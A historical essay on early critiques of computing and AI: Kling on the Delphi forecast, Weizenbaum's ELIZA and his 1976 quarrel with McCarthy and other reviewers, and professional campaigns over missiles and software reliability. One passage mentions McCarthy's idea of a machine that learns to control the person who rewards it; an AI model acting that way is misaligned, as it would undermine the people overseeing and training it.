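Kling called the Delphi study the first comprehensive study of AI's possible impacts and a serious piece of work, but objected that its questions about society lacked a social setting. Nearly everyone favours more useful databases and dislikes censorship, so an expert can rate both without much thought. The answers might change if the expert knew who owned the database or who was censoring whom. A welfare office with better records, for example, gains power over the people who depend on it, and Kling thought technologists were likely to overlook such shifts in power. He wanted a second panel trained in sociology, politics and economics, though he admitted this would take more time and money than the forecasters had.

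The first half of the forecasters' study was defensible, because somebody has to work out which machines are plausible before anyone can investigate what those machines will do, and AI researchers were better placed than sociologists to start. The forecasters could also argue that a general description had some advantages, since nobody in 1973 knew who would own a particular database in 1990. They had also included censorship, so the possibilities they chose were not all flattering.

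Kling had also weakened his own case for a second panel by writing that amateurs often seemed no less accurate than the people who wrote about "social impact", which gives little reason to expect better forecasts from the specialists. But the second panel could have been useful even if its forecasts were no better. If AI researchers considered a product desirable and political scientists considered it dangerous, their disagreement would have shown where to do the careful fieldwork that Kling wanted. He complained that only a trickle of money was available for such work, compared with the money for developing the technology.

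The charge of ritual was harder for the forecasters to answer because it concerned motives. They could reply that it did not show that any particular forecast was wrong, since a researcher who talks about society in order to look responsible may still be right about diagnostic machines.

They could also have questioned Kling's assumption that AI would affect society in much the same way as other computing. The assumption was reasonable for the products he discussed, since a hospital buys a diagnostic program much as it buys other expensive equipment. But McCarthy had described a machine that might learn to control the person who rewarded it, and I. J. Good had described machines that would design their own successors, neither of which a payroll program does. Kling's method was to ask which organisations would use a machine and what their policies were, so he took for granted that the organisations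 would remain in charge of the machine.

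## Joseph Weizenbaum's criticism of AI and the replies, 1966 to 1976

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who became the best-known critic of AI from inside computing, based much of his case on ELIZA, a program that he had written and that people around him were already using. He named it after the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a duchess. Rob Kling and the Delphi forecasters, by contrast, argued mainly about machines that were not yet for sale.

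### How ELIZA worked

ELIZA let people type sentences in ordinary English and replied to them, usually in the manner of a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* how the program did this without understanding the sentences. The program read a sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords, some of which outranked others. Each keyword had a list of templates, and each template had rules for building a reply.

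Suppose someone typed "It seems that you hate me". The keyword "you" led to a template that fits any sentence in which "you" comes somewhere before "me". The program cut the sentence into four parts and turned them into a question:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | any words | you | any words | me |
| Sentence | It seems that | you | hate | me |
| Reply | What makes you think | I | hate | you |

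The procedure replaced the first part with a stock phrase, swapped the pronouns, and copied "hate" into the reply without examining it. "It seems that you flibber me" would have produced the same kind of question about flibbering. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) explains that the working program swapped the pronouns before it tried any templates, and moved on to the next keyword if no template for the first one fitted.

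When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA made an empty remark or returned to something the person had typed earlier. In the conversation Weizenbaum published, the user complains early on that her boyfriend made her come there, and much later types the single word "Bullies". ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. The program had found no keyword and was repeating a stored phrase, although the question looks shrewd. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that early code from Weizenbaum's archives, running with the rules he published, reproduced the conversation except in two places, so he does not seem to have improved it much for print.

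*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum wanted a tool for research on conversation between people and machines and did not intend to invent the chatbot. He gave the program the role of a psychotherapist because a program that knows nothing about the world can pass for a good listener in that role. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has some purpose in asking, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies the background knowledge and insight that the listener seems to have.

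### What people made of it

In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum wrote that once a program is explained and people see that it is a collection of simple procedures, "its magic crumbles away". With ELIZA this often didn't happen. In the story he told most often, his secretary wanted to be alone while she typed to the program, even though she knew it understood nothing. Nothing in his 1966 explanation suggests that he was mocking anyone, though he later called ELIZA a parody of a therapist, and eMHIC, a network for digital mental health, describes it as satire.

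The secretary's wish for privacy doesn't prove that she was deceived, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, asked whether ELIZA's users were really confused, or whether many of them found it useful while "well knowing that they are at best talking to themselves". He rightly thought the answers so far were speculative, because Weizenbaum had striking anecdotes but had not counted how many users believed the program understood them.

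Weizenbaum had better evidence that some specialists took computer therapy seriously. Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966), in *A computer method of psychotherapy*, proposed a system that could handle "several hundred patients an hour", with human therapists helping to design and run it. Their paper appeared in February, a month after Weizenbaum's, so they can hardly have written it in response. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford who had his own program, argued in 1967 that mental hospitals dehumanised patients by herding thousands of them together, and that computers might allow more individual treatment. Weizenbaum came to think that using computers for therapy would itself dehumanise patients.

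ELIZA's reception was only part of what made Weizenbaum a critic. At a RAND symposium in 1965, before he published the program, he called computers potentially dangerous and predicted that computer people would soon need a doomsday clock like the one atomic scientists used to show how close the world was to catastrophe. He wanted his colleagues to learn to say "I will not do this".

### The 1972 article and the 1976 book

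Weizenbaum made his case to scientists generally in "On the Impact of the Computer on Society", which *Science* published in May 1972, a month before the Villa Serbelloni meeting. According to Powell, he complained that the typical essay on the subject ended by relying on computer scientists to protect everyone from computers. He thought the most important effects would be side effects, especially on how people saw themselves. He wrote that people had come to think so thoroughly in technical terms that they had "abdicated to technology the very duty to formulate questions".

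An example from his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, illustrates this complaint. According to University of St Andrews lecture slides of the same title, some American scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think moral opposition would be enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines as a technical alternative. They asked which weapon would work better but not whether anyone should be using one. Weizenbaum called this kind of thinking "instrumental reason", meaning the efficient choice of means to an end that nobody questions.

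The book makes at least four separate claims about computers, and they depend to different degrees on what computers can do:

| Weizenbaum's claim | Does it depend on feasibility? |
|---|---|
| Machines cannot understand people as other people do | Yes |
| Some tasks should not go to machines even if machines could do them | No |
| People already rely on programs that nobody understands, so nobody takes responsibility for the results | No, because such programs already existed |
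| AI researchers serve military sponsors | Partly, because the sponsorship was a fact but some of the harm would follow only if the research succeeded |

In March 1976 John McCarthy circulated a hostile draft review of Weizenbaum's book over ARPA's computer network, and other researchers sent him their own comments. Weizenbaum's answer reached McCarthy on 16 April, and McCarthy had written a rejoinder by 18 April. SIGART's newsletter then printed an exchange between the two men and Benjamin Kuipers, a graduate student at MIT's AI laboratory. In November, Stanford issued *Three reviews of J. Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which collected McCarthy's review, Lederberg's and one by Bruce Buchanan, who worked on DENDRAL and the medical program MYCIN.

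Some of the quarrel was personal and had no bearing on whether Weizenbaum's claims were true. McCarthy had linked the book to the "new left", the radical student movement of the 1960s, and to a struggle over appointments at MIT. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) called the remark about appointments "simply indecent" and compared the political label to calling someone a "commie". In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) agreed to omit or rewrite the sentence about the new left and to reformulate the other charge.

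### Can a machine understand a person?

In his draft, McCarthy wrote that the book's first main point was that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as people. This was a misreading. Weizenbaum quoted page 210 of the book, where he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could attain. He had argued that a computer's intelligence, however great, must remain "alien" in some human affairs because a computer learns about the world through different experiences from a human being's.

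This was also an argument against Herbert Simon, who had suggested that an ant is a simple system whose path is complicated mostly because the ground is, and had applied the same idea to people. In an essay published before the book, Weizenbaum (1975) criticized science for deliberately simplifying reality and then accepting the simplified version as "complete and exhaustive". Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, accepted the general point. He wrote that the methods of any science capture only one aspect of what it studies, and that it was a matter of personal faith whether some aspects of the world would always escape scientific description.

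McCarthy objected that people who are both deaf and blind grow up with very different experiences from everyone else, yet many develop surprisingly similar views of the world. The example shows that a large difference in experience need not prevent understanding, so Weizenbaum needed to say which experiences matter and why. But a deaf and blind child still has a human body and a family, and a computer has neither. Lederberg found Weizenbaum most persuasive on this point. In his view, compassion and judgment need the lifelong experience of being human, including "having shared love".

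Neither McCarthy nor Weizenbaum discussed learning from enormous quantities of human writing, which is how computers have since acquired most of their knowledge of people. Today's programs can discuss grief or jealousy in detail without having felt either. Weizenbaum's readers would have expected much less of a machine, but this ability does not settle whether a program's understanding is like a person's.

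McCarthy also wrongly accused Weizenbaum of arguing that AI researchers should give up if they had not solved a problem in twenty years. Weizenbaum replied by quoting a passage in which he had warned against concluding that something was impossible merely because nobody yet knew how to do it. McCarthy conceded that the book contained such passages, but complained that it was full of assertions followed by counter-assertions. Other readers have also found the book hard to interpret. Lederberg took Weizenbaum to be saying that machines would never show much creative imagination, and Sarasin (2022), rereading the book more than forty years after its German edition, found it sweeping and contradictory.

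### Psychotherapy and the tasks machines should not do

Buchanan tried to turn the book into an explicit argument. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reconstructed it in two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever people cannot put into a language.
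3. Therefore, it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

He doubted the first premise, because it is sometimes good to treat people anonymously, such as when counting their votes. The second premise is about what computers can do, so on this reconstruction the conclusion would fail if someone built a computer with enough understanding. Parts of the book support Buchanan's reading. Weizenbaum wrote that because "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", people should not now give them tasks that demand wisdom, which leaves open what to do if that changes.

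Kuipers accepted a similar limit on using computers as judges and psychiatrists. He thought an enormous cultural gulf would separate people from an intelligent computer, and that professionals need to share a good deal of culture with their clients. But he described keeping computers out of these roles as a technical judgment "rather than as a moral judgment". On his view, the objection would no longer apply if engineers closed the gulf.

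In his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum gave a different argument about psychotherapy. He feared that treatment by a computer would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects, even if it relieved every symptom it was meant to relieve. He compared this to surgeons, who must treat a patient's body as an object while they operate, and some of whom come to see everyone that way. He believed the harm to human culture would be too great to accept.

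McCarthy could not see what was wrong with machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" some disorders. McCarthy answered that lobotomy does not cure anyone if it destroys essential parts of the personality. They therefore disagreed about lobotomy only over the meaning of "cure". McCarthy's meaning was more helpful, because a doctor who used it would count damage to the personality as a failure of the treatment. The two men were also closer in practice than their tone suggests. McCarthy said there was no therapy program he would support and that work on one was premature until researchers understood mental processes better, but he objected to the idea that such research was obscene in itself.

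Lederberg wanted to know whether computer therapy could be tested and whether it was worth its cost. He thought a machine might help patients understand themselves, much as a book can. Researchers have since run controlled trials of therapy chatbots, and some have reported fewer symptoms of depression. Such trials answer much of Lederberg's question, but they do little to settle Weizenbaum's, because comparing two groups of patients cannot measure a change in how a whole society thinks about people. Weizenbaum, however, offered no evidence that this change would occur. His claim that computer therapy "necessarily" produces the harmful self-image is too strong, because patients can use a program as they use a book.

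### Who decides what is obscene?

Weizenbaum called some projects "obscene" and thought scientists should refuse them outright, including connecting an animal's brain to a computer. He also wanted scientists to renounce work with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", and to avoid replacing human respect, understanding and love with machinery. He offered these as his own criteria and ended the book by asking readers to find the courage to say no when an inner voice told them to.

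McCarthy asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty of obscenity. He also worried about who would enforce the principle. He believed that a movement to assess new technology was seeking the power to approve scientific work, and that Weizenbaum was helping it. Weizenbaum answered that people did not need experts to guide them on moral questions. After rereading the passage that had alarmed him, McCarthy accepted that Weizenbaum was not setting himself up as a judge of others, but he still expected other people to use such vague principles to judge.

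Buchanan's criticism was more damaging. He wrote that we do not know what another person's conscience says, so we "do not necessarily feel safer knowing it has been consulted". An engineer who approves a dangerous project may have consulted his conscience as carefully as Weizenbaum did. Buchanan also noted that almost any research important enough to matter in the next century would have side effects nobody could foresee, so the guideline excluded too much. He was dismayed that Weizenbaum, writing about gene splicing, had asked why a refusal should need any explanation. Buchanan asked how the public and its representatives could make informed decisions if scientists did not give reasons for stopping or continuing their research.

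Weizenbaum reasonably feared that looking for acceptable reasons could keep people from saying that something is wrong. The scientists who proposed landmines had been so anxious to give such reasons that they never simply called the bombing wrong. But a person can call something wrong and also explain why. Weizenbaum did both when he answered McCarthy on psychotherapy, and the explanation improved his case.

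Weizenbaum wrote a five-page answer to McCarthy's angrier review, but he never replied in detail to Buchanan's, which made the most careful objection to the book. In September 1976 he told Buchanan that the review was not offensive, so he did not feel "compelled by anger" to respond, and that it was too deep to answer without more thought and time than he had.

### Programs that nobody understands

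The reviewers conceded most on Weizenbaum's claim about programs that people already used. He thought such programs could leave no one responsible for a bad outcome, even if no one had been lazy or dishonest. In a hospital, for example, a doctor might follow a program's drug recommendation because the program is usually right. If the patient dies, the doctor can blame the program, but each programmer wrote only part of it, and nobody can reconstruct why it recommended that drug.

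Buchanan admitted that computer programs are often so complex that no person understands the basis for their decisions. He called this "a great shortcoming", though one that researchers had noticed. He replied that a competent manager understands how a program reaches its decisions and stays willing to overrule it. He added that programs become less dangerous when they can show their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions. Users of MYCIN could already ask why it requested a piece of information and how it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the rules it had applied. But MYCIN's knowledge was written as separate rules, and many large programs had no such rules to display.

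Lederberg thought that some problems were too complicated to solve unless programs grew beyond what programmers could write out in detail. He accepted that people might then have solutions they did not understand. He wrote that they should not trust such a program merely because they had designed it intelligently; it would have become "another experiment, to be validated only by experience". This is a sensible rule for a program that analyses molecules, because a chemist can find and survive its mistakes, but it does not help with Norbert Wiener's example of a machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons.

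Kuipers insisted that "a human is responsible for any act of a machine", at least until somebody could say what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. He saw that this was difficult because computers are more capable than other machines of acting in ways nobody anticipated. His principle requires some person to answer for the hospital's mistake, but does not specify whether this should be the doctor, the programmers or the hospital, each of which would have an excuse.

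Weizenbaum also feared that programmers with no understanding of theory might produce intelligent programs that taught nobody anything about the mind. Kuipers was less worried about this, and thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that anyone could solve the hard problems of intelligence without a deep theory. Weizenbaum has turned out to be closer to the truth on this point. Developers train today's most capable programs on vast numbers of examples, and can explain only part of how the programs work.

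McCarthy's reply barely addressed the problem. He wrote that when someone puts wrong assumptions into a computer program and gets wrong answers, the assumptions are to blame, not rationality or logic. His examples were the Defense Department and the Meadows group, whose computer model had predicted in 1972 that economic growth would run into physical limits. His argument is correct as a defence of logic, but people can blame the assumptions only if they can find them, which may be impossible in a program that no one understands.

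Donald Michie also shared Weizenbaum's worries but took the opposite side. In his review, as quoted by Powell, he predicted that scientists who believed, as he did, that reason and technology were "on balance, forces for good" would react against "Weizenbaum's demagogy". The prediction shows which side Michie was on more than it refutes Weizenbaum's argument. Michie was as worried as Weizenbaum about programs that nobody could understand, but he wanted more research to make them understandable, while Weizenbaum wanted people to decline to build some of them.

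### Military sponsors and machines that listen

ARPA was paying for research on programs that could understand speech. Weizenbaum wrote that the sponsor saw this as "a long step toward a fully automated battlefield". He added as his own opinion that governments and other large organisations would use such programs to listen in on conversations. McCarthy's draft combined the two statements and accused him of saying that the Defense Department supported the research to snoop on telephone calls. Weizenbaum denied saying this, and cited a *New York Times* report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency was already using computers to sort virtually all the telegrams and other non-telephone messages leaving the United States. He inferred that the agency left out telephone calls only because computers could not yet recognise speech.

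McCarthy did not respond to this inference in his rejoinder. He defended the Defense Department in general, saying that scientists' estrangement from it had hurt the country, and offered to stop if Weizenbaum would drop his attacks. Weizenbaum thought the department was "on the whole bad". Neither could have changed the other's mind without first settling an argument about American foreign policy. But Weizenbaum's claim about eavesdropping did not depend on that argument, because a person who approves of the armed forces can still object to the government listening to private calls.

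Lederberg found a weakness in Weizenbaum's argument that McCarthy had missed. Weizenbaum feared machines that could interpret speech but doubted that anyone could build them. A person can consistently want to avoid a danger he thinks improbable, but its improbability makes it less urgent. Lederberg agreed that such machines might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but thought they might also free millions of office workers from typing up other people's words. He said he did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in deciding which innovations were dangerous. Both of Lederberg's predictions have largely come true. Computers now routinely transcribe speech, and documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had used speech recognition to search recorded calls.

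ARPA money had also supported ELIZA, through Project MAC, as Weizenbaum acknowledged in the 1966 paper. He had therefore benefited from the arrangement he was criticising, which gave him better knowledge of how easily researchers could take the money without thinking about the sponsor's purposes.

### Was Weizenbaum alone?

The men who met at the Villa Serbelloni four years before Weizenbaum's book had many of the same concerns, including incomprehensible programs and damage to the human self-image. Powell therefore disputes the common portrayal of Weizenbaum in histories as a lone heretic facing a united profession. The reviews support Powell. Lederberg agreed with Weizenbaum that people must not hand over moral decisions to machines, and Kuipers said that he was restating more calmly some important concerns that Weizenbaum had obscured with "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations". Some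 of the people Weizenbaum was attacking were also willing to meet with him. Kuipers wrote his comments after he and a few others at MIT's AI laboratory held a short seminar with Weizenbaum.

Buchanan thought that Wiener had raised the same concerns in less inflammatory books and had offered a better solution, which was to give people and computers the tasks that suit each. The comparison is not quite fair to Weizenbaum, because his book was mainly about deciding which tasks belong to people, and Wiener's formula provides no way to decide.

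Some of Weizenbaum's support was private. In March 1976 he wrote to the critic Lewis Mumford that many colleagues had thanked him for the book and told him they had similar worries they had never expressed in public. In 1974 he had reported that AI graduate students who read the manuscript agreed that its subjects belonged on the agenda. Both accounts are his own, given to a sympathetic friend, and people tend to be polite when speaking to an author. But Edward Fredkin also described colleagues who shared his fears only in private.

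Mumford was the most important outside thinker Weizenbaum drew on. He had written about cities and technology since the 1920s, and by 1970 he was describing modern society as a "megamachine", a vast organisation made up of people who believe that science and technology can solve every problem. He read the whole manuscript of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, and Weizenbaum credited him with the idea that it sometimes matters when a member of the scientific establishment says what humanists have long said. Weizenbaum also cited Hannah Arendt, the French critic of technology Jacques Ellul, and Max Horkheimer, a German philosopher who had criticised instrumental reason long before him. Like Arendt and Horkheimer, Weizenbaum had fled Nazi Germany, and he repeatedly used the Holocaust to show what efficient people can do when they stop asking what their work is for.

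This reading gave Weizenbaum arguments that few of his colleagues knew, but it also made him easier for them to dismiss. McCarthy told him that he had learned his writing style from Mumford, and was puzzled that Weizenbaum seemed pleased. The ridicule in Weizenbaum's book also made him easier to dismiss. Spectrum Computing's *Idle Worship* recounts that McCarthy had once said people had failed to formalise every aspect of the real world only because they lacked "a sufficiently powerful logical calculus", and that he was working on it. Weizenbaum presented this as absurd in the book, and in his answer he asked whether McCarthy had used the calculus to prove that Mumford and Ellul were wrong.

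Weizenbaum was much more isolated in what he asked people to do. Like the Serbelloni group, Buchanan and Lederberg looked mainly to better programs and more careful use of them. None of the reviewers proposed giving up a line of AI research. McCarthy offered to debate the question at MIT, and suggested as one topic whether ARPA-sponsored speech research was immoral. Ten years later, McCarthy's *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986) still referred readers to his review.

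## Missile defence, software failure and personal data: risks that computing professionals organised around

Weizenbaum wanted scientists to refuse some kinds of work. Computing professionals had been arguing about whether to do so since 1958, mostly over missiles that engineers were already building. In the following years they also organised around unreliable software and government files on citizens, and the campaign over files led to a law.

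### Edmund Berkeley and the ACM committee

Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance actuary who helped found the ACM in 1947, published a monthly magazine for computer people. Early in 1958 he began using it to ask what responsibility they had for ballistic missiles. *On the Procrustean Bed* (Longo, 2013) retells his parable of a locksmith whom a stranger blindfolds and pays to open a safe. The locksmith succeeds after several years, then reads in the newspaper that the safe held a guidance mechanism for weapons that lets the stranger kill anyone in the world. Berkeley argued that locksmiths must find out who owns a safe before opening it, and that the designers of missile guidance had the same duty. His locksmith had reasoned that the stranger would otherwise hire someone else. Wiener had admitted much the same about his own paper in 1947, but still refused to send it.

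In April 1958 Berkeley wrote to about 18,000 computer people to ask whether the magazine should discuss the subject. *Computers and Automation* (1958) reported 217 votes in the first two weeks, with 118 for discussing it, 83 for keeping to technical subjects and 16 expressing other views. People with strong opinions are the most likely to return a ballot, so the result is weak evidence of what the other 17,800 thought. One reader telephoned to say he would have his laboratory at MIT cancel its subscription.

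In June, Berkeley asked the ACM to set up a committee, and its Council agreed. The members were Saul Gorn of the University of Pennsylvania (chair), Arvid Jacobson of Wayne State University, Melvin Shader of IBM, and Berkeley. Their letters, which Longo found in Berkeley's papers, show that their views initially differed widely. Gorn pointed out that many ACM members did government work, and thought that scientists should discover what computers could do regardless of how others might use them. Berkeley replied that the ACM had members in several countries, and that intercontinental missiles would not work without computer scientists. Jacobson answered that loyalty to one's country came before any loyalty to the United Nations.

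The committee also considered the objection that people would make weapons with or without computers. Berkeley answered by describing a machine, not yet built, that would hold a pattern of a person's needs and interests and use it to select what that person should read. He thought this would have serious social consequences. The machine he described resembles the programs that now choose much of what people see online.

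The four men finished their report in late 1958, and *Computers and Automation* reprinted it in 1961. They concluded that a computer person cannot rightly ignore the social effects of the work, leave the judgment to someone else, or avoid choosing when responsibilities conflict. Anyone who thinks an employer's order immoral must argue, resign or both. Their one example of an obviously undesirable application came from William Pickering, the head of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He predicted that a radar set, a telephone circuit and a computer would make the decision to destroy an enemy nation, with no time for a person to check the calculations. Wiener made the same argument about speed a year later, but the danger Pickering described did not depend on machines that could learn.

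The Council had not had time to study the report by December, so it postponed its decision and accepted the report on 4 March 1959. According to *Computers and Automation* (1959), a motion to dissolve the committee failed. Maurice Wilkes, who had built one of the first working computers at Cambridge, had warned that foreign authorities might change the postal classification of ACM publications if they carried such material. Accepting the report committed the ACM to very little, since the committee had asked only for publication, discussion and permission to continue "on a stand-by basis". Over the next two years, the committee arranged two conference sessions and wrote no further reports.

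*The social responsibility of engineers and scientists* (Wood, 1959), a paper for a computer conference held the same week, described opinions ranging from conscientious objection to complete indifference. Wood thought the underlying issue was whether social institutions adapt too slowly to new technology. Berkeley and Jacobson took the argument to the ACM's 1962 conference, where the panel *Social aspects and responsibilities* (Brown, Abt and colleagues, 1962) discussed computers in advanced defence systems.

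People who worked on military computers objected that strong armaments would deter an attack on the United States. Berkeley answered in 1961 that nuclear weapons had made both offence and defence suicidal, and that even a person with the right to kill himself and his enemy had no right to kill a million bystanders. This is a good argument against planning to fight a nuclear war, but it is weaker against the view that missiles prevent one.

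Berkeley became less patient. In August 1972, two months after the Villa Serbelloni meeting, the ACM honoured him at its 25th anniversary dinner. He accused the association of a "gross neglect of responsibility" for not investigating whether computer applications were good or evil. He told people who worked on military uses of computers to leave their jobs, and condemned Honeywell by name for designing anti-personnel bombs. Grace Hopper, a Navy programmer who had worked with him during the war, led several prominent members out of the room while he was speaking.

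### The Garmisch conference on software

Berkeley objected mainly to weapons that worked as intended, but other people worried about systems that did not. In October 1960 a new American radar station in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and its computers reported a missile attack. The equipment had not broken down, but its designers had not allowed for the moon. Officers at air defence headquarters doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The historian Donald MacKenzie discusses the incident in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), his study of attempts to make computer systems trustworthy.

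Eight years later NATO's Science Committee sponsored a conference on the production of software at Garmisch. About fifty people from universities, computer manufacturers and software companies attended. Most of the problems they described were commercial, and the report, NATO (1968), emphasises missed schedules, unmet specifications, training, and whether manufacturers should charge for software separately. But Edward David of Bell Laboratories and Alexander Fraser of Cambridge wrote in a paper for the meeting that large software seemed unavoidably fallible, and that a malfunction could be "a matter of life and death" for individuals, for vehicles carrying hundreds of people and ultimately for nations.

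Participants disagreed about how serious the problems were. Kenneth Kolence, who worked for a software company, disliked the word "crisis" because it was emotional, and thought the trouble was that programmers could not yet meet the demands of certain classes of system. Douglas Ross of MIT replied that healthy arms and legs are no comfort to someone having a heart attack. John Buxton of the University of Warwick pointed out that 99% of computers worked tolerably well. He was right, but the exceptions included the largest and newest systems, which were the ones David and Fraser had in mind. Ascher Opler asked whether such large and complex systems should exist at all, but most of the others preferred to look for better ways of building them.

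Historians have since questioned the usual story of the conference, in which people from across the industry met for the first time and were shocked to find they all had the same problems. Haigh (2010), in *Dijkstra's Crisis*, connects the meeting with a quarrel among academic designers of programming languages, who were not typical of the people writing payroll programs. A second conference, in Rome in 1969, was meant to settle what the new discipline of "software engineering" should teach, but Haigh describes it as ending in acrimony.

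The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the best-known remark of the Rome meeting, that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. A program that takes two whole numbers, each between zero and about four billion, has some 18 billion billion possible inputs, so a computer that tested a million a second would need more than half a million years to try them all. Dijkstra and others wanted programmers to prove mathematically that a program was correct. Such a proof shows that a program meets its specification, so it would have helped with many programming errors, but it would not have prevented the false alarm caused by the moon, because nobody had included the moon in the specification.

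The Garmisch conference named the problem and made research on it respectable in universities, but did not solve it. Shapiro (1997), in *Splitting the Difference*, finds that software specialists spent much of the next 25 years looking for a single best method, although the complexity of software made it unlikely that one existed. Fewer people died than David and Fraser might have expected. MacKenzie counted about 1,100 deaths worldwide in accidents involving computers by the end of 1992, and attributed only about 3% of them to software errors and more than 90% to poor interaction between people and machines. The count covers only accidents reported as involving computers, and does not measure the risk that worried people most, accidental nuclear war.

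### The campaign against missile defence

In March 1969 President Richard Nixon announced Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. Its radars would detect incoming warheads, its computers would tell them apart from decoys and calculate their paths, and its nuclear-armed missiles would destroy them, all within minutes.

Daniel McCracken, who wrote widely used programming textbooks, appealed in *Computers and Automation* (1969) for computer people to sign a statement that the Safeguard anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system was "both bad national policy and bad computing". The campaign took the name Computer Professionals Against the ABM. McCracken was not a pacifist and did not favour unilateral disarmament. He also thought Safeguard would escalate the arms race and waste money, but he wanted the group to concentrate on the computers because other people were already dealing with the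 other issues.

The technical argument has five steps:

1. Large programs contain mistakes that programmers find only when people use the programs under real conditions.
2. Nobody can stage a nuclear attack to find these mistakes, so the system has to work the first time.
3. Simulated attacks can include only what the designers think of, while a real attacker will look for something they missed.
4. The system is hardly worth building unless nearly all of it works.
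5. Therefore, nobody can have good enough grounds for relying on it.

McCracken compared Safeguard to an airline reservation system that its makers test for five years on made-up data. The system's first twenty real customers then arrive without warning, and it must serve them all within seven seconds without a failure.

He thought the radar, computers and weapons together had to be at least 90% effective. If the three fail independently, each must work about 96.5% of the time, because 0.965 × 0.965 × 0.965 is about 0.9. Engineers normally establish such figures by trials, but nobody could hold one fully realistic trial of missile defence. Even 22 perfect trials would leave some doubt about whether a part was good enough, because one that works only 90% of the time has about one chance in ten of passing them all.

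The Apollo 11 Moon landing that same July was a good counterexample, because the spacecraft's guidance programs had never controlled a real landing there before. But a spacecraft's surroundings follow known equations, and no opponent was changing tactics. Weizenbaum made a related argument about missile defence in 1969, that a large computer system becomes reliable only if its surroundings have "a change rate smaller than that of the computer system itself". An airline's programmers can correct mistakes faster than the airline business changes. But an enemy can secretly change its decoys, and the programmers would learn of it during the attack.

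The fourth step is the weakest. McCracken's 90% makes sense for defending cities, where a single warhead can kill hundreds of thousands of people. But Safeguard's main task under Nixon was to protect American missile silos, and a defence that saved only a third of them might still leave enough missiles to retaliate. The Soviet Union also could not have known in advance whether the software would fail, so the system might have deterred an attack even if it would not have worked.

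The campaign had an influential ally in J. C. R. Licklider, who had started ARPA's funding of AI. He wrote the chapter on computing in a 1969 book against the ABM by Abram Chayes, Jerome Wiesner and others, and used the history of earlier large programs to argue that planners habitually underestimate how hard such software is. His evidence was relevant, but it came from other systems, so supporters of Safeguard could always say that this project would be better managed.

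The historian Rebecca Slayton compares the parts that physicists and computer experts played in the missile defence debates in *Arguments That Count* (2013). Kanakia, in *Who Speaks for Science?*, reports her conclusion that people in the 1960s easily dismissed the computing arguments as pessimism. Physicists could calculate how a cloud of decoys would confuse a radar, but computing had no comparable theory of how large programs fail, and its experts had less standing. In August 1969, *IEEE Spectrum* printed a case for the anti-ballistic missile system by Donald Brennan and a case against it by George Rathjens, both known as arms control specialists.

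Outsiders also struggled to find out what the government's own experts thought. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes how officials publicly misrepresented the confidential advice they had received on Safeguard and its predecessor, Sentinel. Sidney Drell, a physicist on one advisory committee, complained that the Pentagon's head of research had credited the committee with recommendations it never made. These misrepresentations made independent critics more useful, even if few people in Washington listened to programmers.

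A senator had told McCracken that 49 senators were against the ABM and 47 for it. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in the system's favour. There is no good evidence that the argument about software changed any senator's vote, though in so close a contest almost any argument could have mattered. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences. The only Safeguard site, in North Dakota, became fully operational on 28 September 1975, and within days Congress moved to close it.

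The builders believed they had proved the critics wrong. The Bell System Technical Journal's *Safeguard Supplement* (1975) says the project was believed to be the most complex real-time combination of software and hardware ever successfully undertaken. If the critics meant that nobody could write such programs or make them meet their specifications, they were wrong. But McCracken's main claim was about a surprise attack by an enemy trying to defeat the system, and Safeguard never faced such an attack.

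### Activists and their opponents

In the spring of 1969 the lawyer Robert Bigelow organised a petition to revive a dormant ACM committee on the social implications of computers. Paul Armer of RAND joined him, as did Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, who had written some of the earliest learning programs. More than a hundred people came to a meeting in Boston on 14 May. Many belonged to Computer Professionals for Peace, a group opposed to the Vietnam War that later became Computer People for Peace. Three days later the ACM Council voted by about 17 to 4 to prepare a plan for the new committee, which grew into a permanent special interest group on computers and society.

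Some readers of Berkeley's magazine were furious. William Harrison, a computer professional for twelve years, wrote that a programmer at the State Department was no better qualified to judge foreign policy than the electrician who worked there. This is a fair objection to a professional society taking a position on Vietnam, but it does not apply to McCracken, who was writing about whether a computer system could do its job. Vernon Maruska, an engineer in Texas, called such activism left-wing and warned of communist revolutionaries.

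Both men made an exception for personal data. Harrison listed "mass data banks" among the subjects on which computer professionals should speak, and Maruska wanted a law to protect privacy from unscrupulous computer users. Privacy drew support from people who disagreed about Vietnam or missiles, which helps to explain why the campaign for it got much further.

### Data banks and the Privacy Act

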